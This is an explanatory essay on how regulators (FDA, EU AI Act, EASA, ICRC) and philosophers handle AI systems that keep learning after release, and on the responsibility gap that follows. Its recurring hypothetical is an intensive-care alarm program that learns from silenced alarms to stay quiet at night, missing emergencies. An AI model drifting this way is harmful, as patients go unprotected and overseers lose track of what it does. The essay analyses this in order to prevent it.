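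- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

One hypothetical example in the guidance is an intensive care program that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, but its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. If tests show that the retrained model meets both requirements, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases the model.

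In the forbidden version of the example, retraining leaves false alarms and sensitivity unchanged but unexpectedly enables the model to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this but needs a new application, because its plan included neither the new claim nor a method for testing it. In another example, the FDA also requires a new application when a manufacturer makes a change that its plan permits but checks the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

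The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original device, so that small losses in performance can't accumulate. If a version fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the cause, the manufacturer must not release it. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek seizure or an injunction.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). Before releasing it, the developers also compared its results in subgroups of patients with the earlier version's.

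Fibresolve is a fixed system that its designers replaced with another fixed system. In the guidance, the FDA also covers software that updates itself, which it calls continuous learning, but says only that it will consider such plans and that boundaries on the automatic updates may help. When the guidance came out in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning they could not adapt. The FDA's August 2025 version keeps the same three parts. So far, then, these plans have mainly made it easier for designers to intervene, and there is little experience of using them for devices that adapt by themselves.

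Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. For 72% of those plans, public documents mentioned all four elements that the team looked for. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The difference is probably largely due to which devices each study counted, since 168 is well below the yearly average in the larger study. By either count, most manufacturers still apply again for significant changes or avoid making them.

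Generative AI fits the arrangement less well. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that such devices can change when their model, prompts, retrieved documents or guardrails change. The model may also belong to another company, which can update it at any time. An FDA discussion paper published in August 2026 asks how a manufacturer could detect and respond to such updates, perhaps through contracts and technical controls. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper also asks whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

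That would be a large change, because current plans set the tests before anyone uses the device. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that it proposes no change of policy. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October. As of June, the Congressional Research Service knew of no FDA-authorised generative AI device.

### Learning under the EU AI Act

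Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", where adaptiveness means the ability to learn while in use. Because of the word "may", the definition also covers fixed systems. Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends on its use, for example in hiring, credit or product safety, and not on whether it adapts.

Article 15(4) adds a requirement for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Their providers, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose the intensive-care program learned on the ward and treated every alarm that a nurse silenced as false. If nurses silence alarms more quickly at night, when patients are trying to sleep, the program might learn to sound few alarms at night,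 leaving little evidence from which anyone could correct it. The bakery program that counted only the loaves it sold had the same fault.

A high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* contrasts such changes with a new software architecture or intended purpose, which can make the system legally a new one.

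This resembles the American plan but differs in two ways. First, the FDA reviews every plan, whereas providers in most of the Act's listed areas of use, such as hiring, carry out the assessment themselves, so they both choose the range of changes and decide whether it is acceptable. Independent bodies have a larger role in biometrics and in regulated products such as medical devices. Second, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of the changes must be. A provider might write that sensitivity will stay above 93% on a named test, or only that the system will improve with use, which would hardly limit the changes at all.

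Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A system can therefore run for years without its designers and still comply, as long as somebody can step in. If the system adapts, it becomes harder for staff to understand, because their experience is of an earlier version and the provider would have to explain what had changed.

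Little of this is binding yet. The definition has applied since February 2025, but a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also changed Article 43, and the Commission's site still shows the old wording. The guide lists 11 changes, none of them to the exception for learning systems.

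### Aviation and the frozen model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. This guidance covers "offline" learning, which takes place before approval, and the model is then frozen for use in flight. The guidance doesn't provide a way to approve learning in operation.

Nearly all the work therefore happens before the system enters service, in a process that EASA calls learning assurance. The developer first specifies the conditions in which the system will work, then shows that the training data cover those conditions, that the trained model performs well on cases it has not seen, and that it still does so once installed on the aircraft's computer. During operation, the airline records data so that the developer can check whether the assumptions still hold. If they don't, the developer can train a new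 model on the ground and seek approval for it.

The advantage is that everyone knows which system the evidence describes. Every aircraft with the same software version has the same model, so a fault on one is a warning about all of them. The disadvantage is delay. An airport may repaint its runway markings months before a retrained model reaches the aircraft that land there, and until then crews must use a system that recognises the markings less reliably. The delay is easier to accept while pilots can take over, the situation EASA's guidance mainly addresses.

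The AI Act affects aircraft indirectly. Only a handful of the amended Act's articles apply directly to products such as aircraft, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include human oversight and the rule on feedback loops. The exception for changes determined in advance is in a different part of the Act, so the amendment doesn't oblige aviation regulators to copy it. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning its guidance into more detailed specifications.

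### Weapons: limiting where and for how long

The May 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is not a regulator, has been one of the main proposals in the international debate on autonomous weapons. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, such as the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle. The person who activates it doesn't choose the particular target or know exactly when and where it will strike.

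The ICRC wants governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to ban those that target people. A weapon that kept learning after activation would be an obvious candidate for the first ban, because its users would know less and less about what it would treat as a target. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommends limits on the kinds of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used, for example only where there are no civilians. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to deactivate them in time.

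Limits on duration and area make even a weapon that does not change after release more predictable, because they limit how much its surroundings can vary. Suppose a weapon attacks anything that resembles a tank. A commander who releases it for an hour over two kilometres of road can first check that there are no tractors or buses on that stretch. That check is little help in predicting what will be on the road in a month, or what is in the next valley.

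Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires many countries to review a new weapon before using it. Like a device approval, this review has limited value if the weapon changes afterwards. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting specific rules for autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

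| Regime | Fixed in advance | Left open | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The original device, the list of changes and the tests for each | What an updated model will do in a particular case | Law, with non-binding guidance |
| EU high-risk systems | The changes that the provider documented at the first assessment | How precisely the provider must describe them | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
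| Aviation (EASA) | The trained model | How anyone could approve learning in flight | Guidance |
| Weapons (ICRC) | Kinds of target, duration, area and scale of use | The exact target, time and place of each strike | Recommendation, with talks about to start |

### Matthias's argument

Suppose the intensive-care program does learn to stay quiet at night, and a patient dies because no alarm sounds. The nurses used it as instructed. The programmers didn't write a rule about night-time and didn't know the program had learned one. Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be held responsible in cases like this.

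Matthias starts from the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to change it. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets this condition. The manufacturer is responsible for defects, and an operator who ignores the manual is responsible for the consequences. But if a machine keeps learning, its behaviour comes partly from experience that the manufacturer never saw, and what it has learned may be spread over thousands of numerical weights that nobody can read like a list of rules. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, so neither has the necessary control, and blaming either would be unjust. Blaming the machine makes no sense, at least with present machines. Matthias concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional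 ideas of responsibility can't fill.

Responsibility doesn't normally require predicting the exact event. Matthias is right that the programmers couldn't have predicted this silence on this night, but a driver who goes through a village at twice the speed limit can't predict which child will run into the road either. The driver is still to blame for hitting one, because they knew this kind of harm could happen and could have prevented it by slowing down. Matthias's argument therefore works only if nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm, or how likely it was. This is sometimes true of learning systems, but the fact that they learn doesn't prove it.

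### Releasing the system is a choice

The most direct reply is that somebody decided to release the program knowing that it would change in ways nobody could foresee. If the designers did not know what it might learn from silenced alarms, they had reason to test it longer, stop it learning from that signal or keep it off the ward. On this view, unpredictability makes them more responsible, because they knew about it.

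This works well for the night alarms. Staff in intensive care often silence alarms for reasons unrelated to whether they are false, and a competent designer would have found that out. It works less well if the designers tested carefully, set sensible limits and still met a kind of failure no reasonable person would have foreseen. Then releasing the program was not wrong, and it is hard to say what anyone should be blamed for. One could call this an accident, like the failure of a well-made tyre. Defenders of Matthias would reply that learning machines turn what used to be rare accidents into a regular way of making decisions.

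Robert Sparrow considers the same reply for weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Commanders already accept responsibility for artillery shells that may miss, so perhaps they could do the same for an autonomous weapon. Sparrow thinks this becomes less fair the more the weapon chooses its own targets. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war. The ICRC's limits on time and area partly meet this objection, because a commander who chose the road and the hour has made a decision specific enough to answer for.

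Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) propose in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that a high-ranking person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever a machine does. This would give people a strong motive to be careful, and victims would know whom to approach. But agreeing to accept punishment doesn't make someone guilty. If the designers hid a known defect from the officer who agreed, most people would want to blame the designers.

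### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask what must be true of a system, and of the people around it, for someone to remain responsible. Their account has two conditions and builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. An alarm, for example, should sound because a patient is in danger. The program that goes quiet at night fails because it has come to respond to how quickly nurses press a button. It fails even if a nurse sits beside it all night, because the nurse's presence doesn't make it respond to the patient's danger.

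The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Nobody has to predict each alarm. But if only the engineers understand the learning method and only the nurses understand the ward, there may be no single person who meets the condition.

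Neither condition requires a human at the controls or a fixed system. An adaptive program could satisfy tracking better than a fixed one, by continuing to recognise danger as treatments and patients change. Tracing is harder to maintain over a long period. The engineer who understood the program at release may have left, and the program may have changed so much that this engineer wouldn't recognise it. To keep tracing satisfied, someone would have to update their understanding of the program regularly, which demands more than being able to press a stop button.

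These conditions describe how to prevent a gap, so they can't show that gaps never occur. If a company releases a system that meets neither condition, we still need the earlier reply that the company chose to release it. The conditions help specify what was wrong with that choice.

### Liability without fault

When a patient dies, the family may need money whether or not anyone behaved badly. The law has long made some people pay for harm without proof that they were at fault, such as employers for what their staff do at work, and keepers of dangerous animals. A dog's owner can't predict every bite, but benefits from keeping the dog, is best placed to control it and can buy insurance. These three reasons for making the owner pay also apply to a company that sells a learning machine.

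The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. According to a recital, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to rejecting Matthias's conclusion, at least for compensation. The family would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, although a court may presume some of this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

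The directive also keeps a defence that reopens part of the gap. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect at release or while the product was still under its control. A manufacturer that continues to update a program has to meet this standard for longer than one that gives up control after the sale. Member states can remove the defence. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss, so a shop whose AI agent gave away its stock would have to rely on its contract.

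In the United States, FDA approval can affect who pays when a device causes harm. The Supreme Court decided in 2008 that the FDA's most thorough form of approval blocks many state-law claims that a device was unsafe. The lighter procedure, which most AI devices go through, generally does not block such claims.

John Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that after a death, people want compensation but also look for someone who deserves punishment, and that paying damages without fault doesn't identify such a person. He sees a danger that they will blame somebody who doesn't deserve it. In a hospital, that could easily be the nurse on duty.

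### Does an approved range of changes close the gap?

An approved plan undermines Matthias's premise for the changes it covers. Suppose the intensive-care program starts with a sensitivity of 95%, its plan allows a loss of two percentage points in return for fewer false alarms, and the hospitals using it see 10,000 emergencies a year. The original version would miss about 500 of them, and an updated version could miss 700 and still be within the margin. Nobody can predict who the additional 200 patients will be, but the manufacturer asked for that margin and the FDA accepted it. Both can explain why they thought it worthwhile, and either could have insisted on a smaller one.

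The plan closes the gap only for what it measures. Suppose one group of patients accounts for 5% of the emergencies. If sensitivity in that group fell from 95% to 55% and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would fall by exactly two points:

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 55% = 93%

The program would then miss 225 emergencies a year in this group instead of 25. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will detect changes in subgroups, so a manufacturer that never checked would bear some responsibility. But patients can be divided into far more subgroups than a plan can include tests for.

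The problem with the night alarms could go undetected in the same way. If the test data include enough night-time emergencies, with doctors' judgements of which were real, the altered version will fail and never reach the ward. If nobody thought to include them, it may pass. Whether anyone is to blame then depends on whether they should have thought of it, which is an ordinary question of negligence. A plan makes that question easier to answer because it is a dated record of the risks the manufacturer considered and the tests it chose.

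There may never be enough evidence about the current version of a fast-adapting program, as with the delivery robot that changed every month. Even if a new version's true sensitivity is 95%, its manufacturer needs about 460 emergencies to have an even chance of showing, with the usual statistical confidence, that the figure is above 93%. For a program that adapts to a single ward with 100 emergencies a year, collecting that many would take more than four years for one update. Pooling data from many hospitals would require them all to use the same version, so the program could no longer adapt to each ward.

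When software rather than a person approves updates, nobody decides to release a particular version, and the last human decision may be the design of the test, made years before. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition could still hold if a named person keeps reviewing the results and understands them. Otherwise there may be a full record of how the program changed but nobody who knows what it means. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after release, and an operator that substantially modifies the system takes on the provider's obligations. It is less clear who has made the modification if a hospital's own data caused the program to change beyond the range its provider described.

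A provider would struggle to write a useful plan for a language-model agent. Two or three percentages can summarise how the intensive-care program changes, but an agent may change by adding a sentence to its notes, and nobody can list all the sentences it is permitted to add. The provider can limit what the agent is allowed to do, such as how much it may refund, and answer for that limit. Within the limit, the agent is left to judge how to treat a particular customer fairly, using notes that the provider may never have read.
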